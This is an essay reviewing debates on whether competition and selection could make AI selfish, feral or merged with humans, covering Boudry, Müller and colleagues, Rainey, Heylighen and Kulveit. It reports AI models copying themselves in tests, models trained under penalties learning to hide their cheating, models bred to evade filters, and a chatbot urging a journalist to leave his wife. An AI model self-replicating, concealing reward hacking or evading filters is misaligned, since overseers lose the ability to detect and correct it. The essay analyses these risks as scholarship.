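The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think that today's AI is domesticated. Their paper *The Selfish Machine* responds to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that competition among AI companies already amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian spaces, which place populations according to features such as how faithfully offspring inherit traits and how smoothly success changes as a trait changes. Bacteria in a pond are close to the paradigm of Darwinian evolution. They argue that evolution moves further from this paradigm as intelligent agents direct it more. Companies vary and select AI systems, which is enough to meet Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection. But companies choose with foresight and mostly want obedience and helpfulness, so even ruthless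 competition need not produce selfish AI.

Domestication depends on human control over reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out that house cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them roam unsupervised. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI could be a grave danger if it went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

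The disagreement is about how close the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues see a step towards it in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model rewrite it and tests the result. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry rightly replies that people wrote the tests and that the tests largely determine which agents have offspring. His comparison of AI with chess computers, which have improved for decades without becoming any harder to control, is less convincing. Playing better gives a chess program no influence over its own copying, because it can only choose moves, but an agent that writes and runs code could have such influence.

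The two sides also disagree about models that anyone can download and modify. Users may select these for holding people's attention, evading filters or attacking computers, whatever the original developer wanted. Boudry calls this breeding by many breeders, which is how most crops and dogs came about, and says any harm would come from human intentions, not blind evolution. But his reassurance depended on breeders wanting docile AI, and someone who breeds a model to evade filters is selecting for one that is harder for other people to control.

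Boudry condensed his criticisms into a commentary that *PNAS* published in July 2026 with a reply from the original team. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that deception gives AI leverage over people, and that models have already copied themselves in tests without explicit instructions. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability, but say it removes one obstacle to the ecosystem scenario. Because the worst outcome could be societal collapse, they invoke the precautionary principle and call for regulation now.

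Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels. He also points out that dog breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for millennia without knowing anything about genes. His main argument is that a deployed language model only imitates the deceivers in its training text, because nothing about its future copying depends on whether it fools anyone. By contrast, the genes for a moth's deceptive wing markings spread because the markings fool birds. He also argues that evolved creatures have lasting drives tied to their own preservation, while an AI system's "goals" are narrow targets that come from its task.

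That fairly describes a model in use, but not one in training. Training strengthens whatever scored well, including an answer that only looked good to the grader. In Baker and colleagues' study, penalties taught models to hide their cheating, which is the kind of feedback that Boudry says is absent. Developers acted as the breeder in that study, and no model was struggling to survive, so the result gives little reason to expect an instinct for self-preservation. But developers can select for concealment without wanting it, a problem dog breeders seldom had.

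Boudry thinks that feral AI will probably appear some day, by accident or through malice, and that it would be very hard to eradicate. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AI doing much of the hunting. His reason is that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison may not hold, because a parasite needs its host, whereas Müller and colleagues worry about AI that competes with people for the same resources. Boudry admits that early humans wiped out several large animals, but he notes that those animals had nothing like tame AI to defend them.

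Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents, which leaves regulators with the problem of recognising one in time. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that assessors look at five properties of a system:

- whether it can create copies or new instances of itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
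- whether it can vary them, for example by rewriting or merging
- what selects among the variants, such as rewards, benchmarks or sales
- what it can reach outside itself, such as browsers, cloud computers or robots

Under Rana and Singh's thresholds, developers of high-impact agents would have to keep records of each system's ancestry and be able to revoke every variant. They could not release an agent able to obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, though none of the thresholds is numerical. Rana and Singh count benchmarks as a selection pressure in their list of five properties, so a Darwin Gödel Machine confined to a laboratory would have most of the properties. Access to the outside world and copying without approval probably deserve more weight than the others, because together they would let a breeder scenario turn into an ecosystem one.

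### How a partnership could start to reproduce

A merger of people and AI faces a different problem. Selection can act on partnerships as wholes only if the partnerships reproduce, but reproduction is so complex that it usually has to evolve through selection. Rainey's solution is ecological scaffolding, in which outside conditions make groups vary, reproduce and resemble their parent groups before they can do so by themselves.

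He imagines a pond where bacteria need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. One cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat. When the mat gets too heavy, it sinks, and a cell from another mat takes over the empty reed. The mats therefore have parents and offspring, even though no cell has evolved to live in a group. Cells that grow slowly but make a long-lasting mat can do better over time than fast-growing cells whose mats soon collapse.

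Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell ran an experiment on the same principle for Rainey's paper. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which differed only in whether they glowed red or green. An even mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the 60 communities and moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, so each chosen community left two offspring and the others left none. They repeated this for 35 cycles, or ten weeks. When they chose communities at random, the green cells, which grow faster, took over every well. When they chose the communities closest to yellow, both colours persisted.

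Selection among the communities had overcome selection among the cells, even though the communities inherited their colour only loosely, since chance alone typically shifts the proportions by about five percentage points in a sample of 100 cells from an even mixture. Rainey expects that with continued selection the two strains would evolve ways of keeping the mixture even, such as sticking together, and would eventually need no experimenter. Mathematical models support this prediction, but the experiment did not go that far, and an experimenter chose the communities throughout.

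### An AI handed down from parent to child

Rainey then puts a person and a personal AI device in place of the two strains. Suppose the law requires everybody to have such a device, and parents to copy the contents of theirs onto a new one for each child. The devices then reproduce when people do. They differ because each has adapted to its user. If they also affect how many children people have, perhaps through health or the choice of a partner, successful pairs of person and device leave more pairs like themselves. The law has the same role as the experimenters' wells. The devices need people from the start, and Rainey expects selection to make people need the devices as well, until the law is no longer necessary.

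He thinks inheritance from one parent would work best, as it does for mitochondria. He also worries that a state or a religious group could tamper with what gets copied and steer people's behaviour for generations.

One objection is that families could hand down hammers in the same way, since hammers also affect survival and their design has improved over time. Rainey accepts the likeness but replies that AI learns from its user and responds immediately, so the two could adapt to each other much faster. But the same learning is a problem for inheritance, because a device that keeps learning from the child may soon have little in common with the parent's.

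Selection among versions of an AI is limited in any case by how slowly people reproduce. Suppose 1% of people have a version that gives them 2.2 children on average instead of 2, and every child receives an exact copy from one parent. The ratio of this version to the others grows by 10% per generation, so the version takes 48 generations, or about 1,200 years, to reach half the population, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months.

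Today's assistants aren't inherited in the right way either. Millions of unrelated people share one model, and its developer updates it for all of them at once. A child who opens an account gets the same model as a stranger's child, much as a legume seedling picks up its bacteria from the soil rather than from its parent plant. The personal layer of saved memories and settings could run in families, and Rainey notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and information on them. For natural selection to act on that layer, it would have to keep affecting how many children people have even as companies repeatedly replaced the model underneath it.

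Sharing a model also separates the interests of the partners. A device that passes only from parent to child, as a mitochondrion does, becomes common only if its owners have many children. A popular model can spread from person to person, as an infection does, and become common even if its users have fewer children than other people.

### Three routes to a merger

In 2025 Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg pointed to signs that people and AI are already becoming interdependent. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists some of them: AI influences whom people meet and what jobs they get, people train the AI that then shapes their behaviour, and many rely on it to remember and decide. In a possible future individual, humans would provide energy and reproduction, and AI would handle information. Hochberg says such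 a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". But these are all signs of dependence, and partners such as the bobtail squid and its luminous bacteria can depend heavily on each other without reproducing together.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, deals with reproduction more directly. Earlier egalitarian transitions joined lineages that had evolved separately, whereas people made AI themselves. He calls a transition autogenic if a lineage produces a new component from within and the component then becomes part of what parents pass to offspring. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, cancer cells have escaped from the animal in which they arose and now spread from host to host, evolving as populations of their own. These cancers remain harmful to their hosts, so they illustrate only how a new lineage can begin. Rainey's example of a component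 that joined its producer comes from laboratory populations of microbes, in which mutant cells that exploited simple groups became the cells from which new groups grew.

He distinguishes three routes by which AI might become part of an individual with humans.

| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Does the partnership reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| AI as lasting infrastructure | No, it persists through retraining and updates | No |
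| Independent AI lineages that form partnerships with people | Yes, by itself | Possibly, if the partners become reliably coupled |
| AI that parents pass on to children | Yes, through copying for each child | Yes |

Rainey puts today's language models on the first route. They change the conditions in which people evolve, but there are no parent and offspring partnerships for selection to act on. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Hochberg co-wrote, reaches a similar view. It likens the current mutual adaptation between people and AI to Lamarckian evolution, in which acquired changes are inherited, and says that Darwinian coevolution would require AI that evolves autonomously. Even Darwinian coevolution might not produce a stable individual, since something would still have to restrain conflict between the partners. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become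 part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey is setting out conditions for recognising a merger, not predicting one.

The second route requires self-replicating AI, which Müller and colleagues want to prevent, as does Boudry. If they succeed, the third route is the main one left, and it requires something like Rainey's law.

Businesses might offer a faster way. They compete, but they don't ordinarily have offspring. If a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system into a new firm, which would recruit its own staff and closely resemble its parent. Selection among such firms would not be limited by the length of a human generation. However, the staff would come from outside each time, like the squid's bacteria, so the result would be more a lineage of AI systems and organisations that used people than a merger with them.

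An organism can become part of a new individual without controlling it. The eukaryotic cell formed from two microbes, one of which gave rise to the nucleus, which came to control the other, now the mitochondrion. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Selection acting on the combined individual would favour whichever arrangement left the most offspring, regardless of which part came first.

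Such a composite need not be a single mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a response to Rainey and Hochberg, Shi (2026) observes that many biological collectives evolve as units without thinking as units, and that people and AI could become more integrated in their thinking without forming a unit of selection. Shi describes five levels of integration, from a tool that the user can put aside to a shared memory of events that both partners maintain and revise. The highest level would require, for example, that a person's recollections change the AI's record and that the record in turn changes what the person later remembers or infers. Shi finds that the lower levels are in use today but that the highest has not been established. People could therefore hand over much of their judgement to AI, and find it hard to take back, without any of the inheritance that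 was necessary for mitochondria to lose their independence.

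## Societies, the global brain and agents made of agents

People depended on their societies long before AI existed, and few could now feed, clothe and heal themselves unaided. Some biologists have wondered whether human society is turning into a higher-level individual. If it is, AI might help complete the process.

### Is society an unfinished individual?

Stearns (2007), in *Are We Stalled Part Way Through a Major Evolutionary Transition*, raised the possibility that humans have stalled partway through the transition from individual to group. Stearns's *Hierarchical Selection and the Human Condition*, the outline of a planned book, links the stall to the agricultural revolution, 300 to 500 generations ago. On this account, farming moved people from small groups of close relatives into large groups of distant relatives, where kinship favours cooperation much less.

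Migration also weakens selection among groups by reducing the inherited differences between them. If a tenth of each group's members move to other groups at random every generation, those differences halve in about seven generations unless something renews them.

Others think the transition is well under way. In *Human societal development* (2023), Yohay Carmel judges societies by their size, specialisation and how well their members can live without them. He finds six transitions since the first farming settlements, the last of which, to a single global network, is tentative.

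In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, McShea (2023) doubts that human societies belong in the same category as complex cells, animal bodies and insect colonies. One reason is that societies are barely distinct entities. A liver cell belongs to only one liver, but a person may belong to a family, a tennis club, a university department and a school board, all with different boundaries.

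McShea also distinguishes between selection for lasting longer, growing larger and leaving more offspring. An aspen can displace its neighbours by growth alone, sending up new stems across a hillside. But complex adaptations mostly come from reproduction, because each offspring is a separate trial and a large population allows many trials at once. Societies mostly last or grow. Some have split or founded colonies, but most have probably left no daughter societies.

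Rainey agrees that societies, unlike hives, do not leave offspring that resemble them. He compares one society replacing another to grey squirrels displacing red ones in Britain.

McShea's other two reasons concern a society's members. First, people are not fixed in one role. A firefighter can become a pianist, whereas a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell, and women who bear children can still do most other work. Second, cells or organisms that combine into a new individual tend to lose parts of their own, as mitochondria lost genes and some worker insects lost their ovaries. Human brains may have shrunk over the past few thousand years, but people have lost nothing comparable and can still survive alone in the wild.

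McShea admits that his evidence is mostly impressionistic, since nobody has collected the data to measure these things. His points about the members are also the weaker half of his case. Permanent specialisation and the loss of parts result from long selection on the larger whole, so we would expect little of either in a transition that started recently.

The lack of reproduction is harder to explain away, and Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, considers it the most important objection. Dinah Davison and Richard Michod try to avoid it by treating sets of traditions, such as those involved in hunting large game, as the new individuals. Nejad Kourki replies that traditions are more like traits of an individual than individuals themselves. He also cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who finds no suitable unit among foragers, because bands differ too little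 for selection to favor some over others and the larger groups that share a language don't act as units. Calling the transition "stalled" may therefore overstate how far it got.

### The global brain

A different tradition identifies wholes by control instead of reproduction. The cybernetician Valentin Turchin used the term metasystem transition for the integration of several systems under a new level of control. Principia Cybernetica's *Metasystem Transitions in Biology* divides this into two steps. First a system duplicates, and then something establishes control over the copies. Cells that stay together after dividing and come to regulate one another's growth would be an example.

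Metasystem transitions also include events that create no new individual. Turchin and Joslyn (1993) describe a sequence in which control of position is movement, control of movement is a simple reflex and, several steps later, control of thinking is culture. An animal that acquires a reflex was already an individual. A metasystem transition therefore need not meet either the individuality criterion or the information criterion.

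Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, applies this approach to the whole of human society. He defines life by self-production rather than reproduction, since a person without children is still alive. Society meets this definition because people and their artefacts together produce more people and artefacts. Only global society is closed enough to qualify, because countries and companies import some of their components and knowledge.

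The global brain is the nervous system of this superorganism. Heylighen argues that as goods and messages move more easily, interactions become more complex and some processes less stable, so society needs more capacity to process information. He expected a computer network that could learn, decide and start actions as well as carry messages. His later definition, in organism.earth's *All quotes from Francis Heylighen's*, includes "all human and technological agents" interacting through the internet. In a drought, for example, such a system might detect the failing harvest, retrieve records of earlier shortages and redirect shipments before prices rose. AI would supply the coordination, the memory and some of the control.

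AI could plausibly do all this, but it would not make global society an evolutionary individual. There is only one global society, so it has no rivals to outbreed, and it has no offspring unless it founds colonies on other planets, as Heylighen imagines. The parts of the global brain have not been through selection among competing wholes, and neither have a company's safeguards for its AI agents.

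Some of Heylighen's own claims are modest. According to Principia Cybernetica's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, his 1995 paper with Donald Campbell concluded that humanity could not yet be seen as a superorganism. In 2007 he was less concerned with whether society is strictly a superorganism than with whether it is useful to model it as one. The model does seem useful for noticing what a society needs in order to function.

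A company can become highly coordinated without reproducing. Suppose a chain of ten supermarkets grows to a thousand. Head office sets prices, keeps records of unreliable suppliers and moves stock to shops that are running out, and AI may help with each of these. When a rival cuts its prices, the whole chain can respond within hours. But the chain has only grown, in McShea's sense, and no daughter company inherits its methods. The new shops aren't offspring of older ones either, because head office opens them all from one plan. A good idea in one shop therefore spreads only if managers adopt it. Employees can leave, and the number of children they have need not depend on the company's success.

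Wages, contracts and supervision hold such a company together, and people have to design and maintain them. A theory of how the company works needs to explain its aims and those of its employees, but does not need to mention descendants.

### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group called Alignment of Complex Systems, is looking for a theory of this kind. He calls the subject hierarchical agency. A superagent is an agent composed of other agents, called its subagents. A company made up of employees is an obvious example. Kulveit also thinks of his own mind this way, with one part that wants to reduce the risks from AI and another that wants to drink good tea.

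Kulveit takes his test for an agent from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In Filan's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a podcast interview, he says that a system is an agent if a description in terms of beliefs and goals is short and efficient. For example, we can predict much of what a cat will do from the sentence "The cat is chasing the mouse", while a description in terms of muscles and nerves would take pages. Hierarchical agency is present when such descriptions are useful for both the whole and its parts.

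Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two companies or two countries. Kulveit thinks there is nothing comparably good for relations between levels. Social choice theory, which studies voting and other ways of combining preferences, starts with agents but usually ends with something else, such as a decision or a contract. He wants a theory in which the whole is the same kind of mathematical object as its parts, so that it could also be part of something larger. The theory should also allow agents to have goals about other levels. For example, a company may want more loyal employees, and a country may want more patriotic citizens. Cartesian frames, an existing way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment, cannot express this because their objects have no goals.

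Kulveit argues that alignment needs such a theory because the people an AI system is supposed to obey disagree with one another and with themselves. His example is Sydney, the code name of a Microsoft chatbot that told a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft presumably did not want this, but it wanted an engaging chatbot, and the journalist wanted a good story and got one. When instructions conflict and nothing specifies how to resolve the conflict, almost any behaviour agrees with some of them. An old proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, but Kulveit complains that it has no equations. He doesn't think researchers can leave the problem to AI assistants, because the assistants would already have settled such conflicts in their own way.

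The Sydney example is stronger evidence that instructions conflict than that subagents are needed. An engineer could rank the instructions by priority without treating any of them as an agent.

One sceptic of the approach agrees that it is important to know when a group counts as a single agent, but suspects that a good answer might let researchers treat each person as one agent. In the sceptic's toy model, a choice is intentional if some set of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best option. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. A player who expects an opponent to anticipate and beat any definite choice does best by tossing, so each player's toss can be intentional. But the two tosses together can't be an intentional choice by the pair, because they give four equally likely results, and however the pair values those results, their average value is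 never higher than that of the best one, which the pair could have chosen outright. The conclusion follows from the definitions, but the definitions leave out nearly everything else about real agents.

Kulveit's definition partly answers such doubts. He claims only that it is sometimes useful to describe people as the only real agents, or a mind as containing smaller ones, not that either description is literally true. Whether an AI system has subagents is then an empirical question. One would have to show, for instance, that treating a model's helpfulness and its caution as separate agents predicts its behaviour better than a simpler description does. Kulveit's examples suggest where to look for such evidence but do not yet provide it, and the theory is still a proposal.

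### Why some conflict may survive

Even without such a theory, evolutionary reasoning may help show how well subagents can be controlled. Coalitional Darwinism, a 2026 proposal, starts from the role of luck in reproduction. In a population of N organisms, chance variation in the number of offspring outweighs fitness differences much smaller than 1/N. By a standard formula, a new mutation that lowers fitness by 0.01% in a population of 1,000 is about nine-tenths as likely as a neutral one to spread to the whole population. A mutation that lowers fitness by 1% is more than ten million times less likely to spread this way than a neutral one.

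The proposal applies this limit to a whole and its parts. A part that benefits at the expense of the whole can spread if its advantage over other parts is large enough for selection to act on, but the harm to the whole is too small for selection among wholes to act on. Wholes are usually fewer than their parts and reproduce more slowly, so selection among them is less precise.

With 10,000 wholes, selection has little effect on harms below about 0.01%. If 100,000 parts contribute equally to each whole and one stops contributing, the harm is only 0.001%, so selection can hardly remove the slacker. But if one part can stop the whole from reproducing, selection against its misuse of that power is as strong as possible. Policing should therefore be strictest for the most powerful parts and remain incomplete for the rest, whose many small harms can build up.

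Some of this leftover conflict may be useful later. Introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt genes, probably descend from genetic parasites that could cut themselves out of RNA, and cells seem to have adapted this ability into their own RNA-editing machinery. Coalitional Darwinism goes further and treats conflict among subagents as a drawback that a lineage tolerates in return for variation.

The 1/N limit is a well-established result in population genetics. Its extension to parts and wholes rests on rough toy models, and the idea that conflict enables exploration is a hypothesis that no simulation has tested. The extension is meant to apply to circuits inside language models, where it would mean that more training doesn't necessarily remove every internal conflict. But training adjusts one network instead of selecting among thousands that reproduce, so it isn't clear what would replace N.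 The noise from training on small batches of data is one candidate, but someone would have to derive the corresponding limit.

### Transitions as learning

Ideas from neural networks have also been applied to evolution. In *Evolutionary Connectionism*, Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) use what is known about learning to address how, in a transition, selection among cells could produce a unit suited to selection among bodies before there are any bodies to select. Rainey proposed that outside conditions can do the selecting at first. Watson and colleagues look instead at how relationships among the parts change.

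In a simple neural network, connections between units that are often active together grow stronger. After enough examples, the network can complete a familiar pattern from a fragment, although no single unit stores the pattern. Watson and colleagues argue that natural selection can adjust the links between genes, between species or between reproducing parts in an equivalent way. A trained network can also handle new examples if they share some structure with the old ones. Evolved relationships might similarly suit new conditions, even though natural selection has no foresight.

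Richard Watson, with Michael Levin and Christopher Buckley, has since developed the comparison for new individuals. The relevant relationships let parts do together what none could do separately. For example, two cells may need to do different jobs, though it doesn't matter which cell does which. No fixed instruction to either cell is right by itself, because the right job for each depends on what the other does.

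Computer simulations support part of this account. In those that Watson and colleagues review, networks of interacting genes evolved to reflect the structure of their environment, for instance by dividing into modules. The idea that the same process creates new evolutionary individuals is so far a proposal.

*Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* makes a related comparison, starting from an exact mathematical identity. Under selection, a type's new share of the population is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. Bayes' rule updates the probability of a hypothesis in the same way, with the likelihood of the evidence in place of fitness. For example, a type that makes up 20% of a population and leaves three times as many offspring as the rest rises to 43%. A hypothesis with a prior probability of 20%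 also rises to 43% if the evidence is three times as likely under it as under its rivals. The paper further interprets the appearance of a new level as the learning of a new structure, which the identity alone does not establish.

### Whether the whole serves its parts

Biologists studying an evolutionary transition want to know how parts came to serve a whole. When the parts are people, they also need the whole to serve them, which its success does not guarantee. A network can learn a pattern without benefiting its units, and a body can thrive while discarding millions of cells.

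Rainey considers what it would take to turn human groups into true evolutionary individuals. A state could assign people to groups, forbid them to have children with outsiders, and make successful groups split and replace the others. Selection would then act on the groups, but only while the state constantly enforced the rules, because people would have strong reasons to break them. The arrangement could sustain itself if each group had a single reproductive line, like a queen bee's, and everyone else gave up having children. Rainey thinks this is extremely unlikely and says the result would be "truly horrific" to people today. It may therefore be fortunate if human society has stalled part way through a transition.

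Milder forms of integration are harder to judge. Carmel predicts that societies will control their members more as they develop, while Heylighen expects more freedom, more diversity and weaker hierarchies. Nejad Kourki cites the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, who found that some early cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine were complex without the top-down control that later became common. More complexity therefore does not seem to require less freedom, but those cities still depended on human work and thought.

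Kulveit told Filan that states and companies treat people well partly because they need them, and would have less reason to if AI did most of their thinking. He compared this to countries rich in oil or diamonds, whose rulers depend less on their citizens and which tend to be less democratic. When Filan mentioned Norway and Australia as exceptions, Kulveit replied that he expected only a general tendency, and that countries which had decent institutions before they found the resources might do better. If he is right, protections for people will be easier to establish while institutions still need people. In this respect, people would be worse off than the mitochondria in Rainey's comparison, which are subordinate but which most complex cells still need.

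Agreement between the parts and the whole would not be enough to protect people either. Members of a cult may sincerely share the cult's goals, so a cult would score as highly as a happy family on a measure that only compared goals. Kulveit distinguishes the two by their effect on members' agency, since a good family makes people more able to pursue their own ends and a cult makes them less able. He wants a theory precise enough to define a superagent's kindness to its subagents, but how to measure the subagents' empowerment is still an open question.
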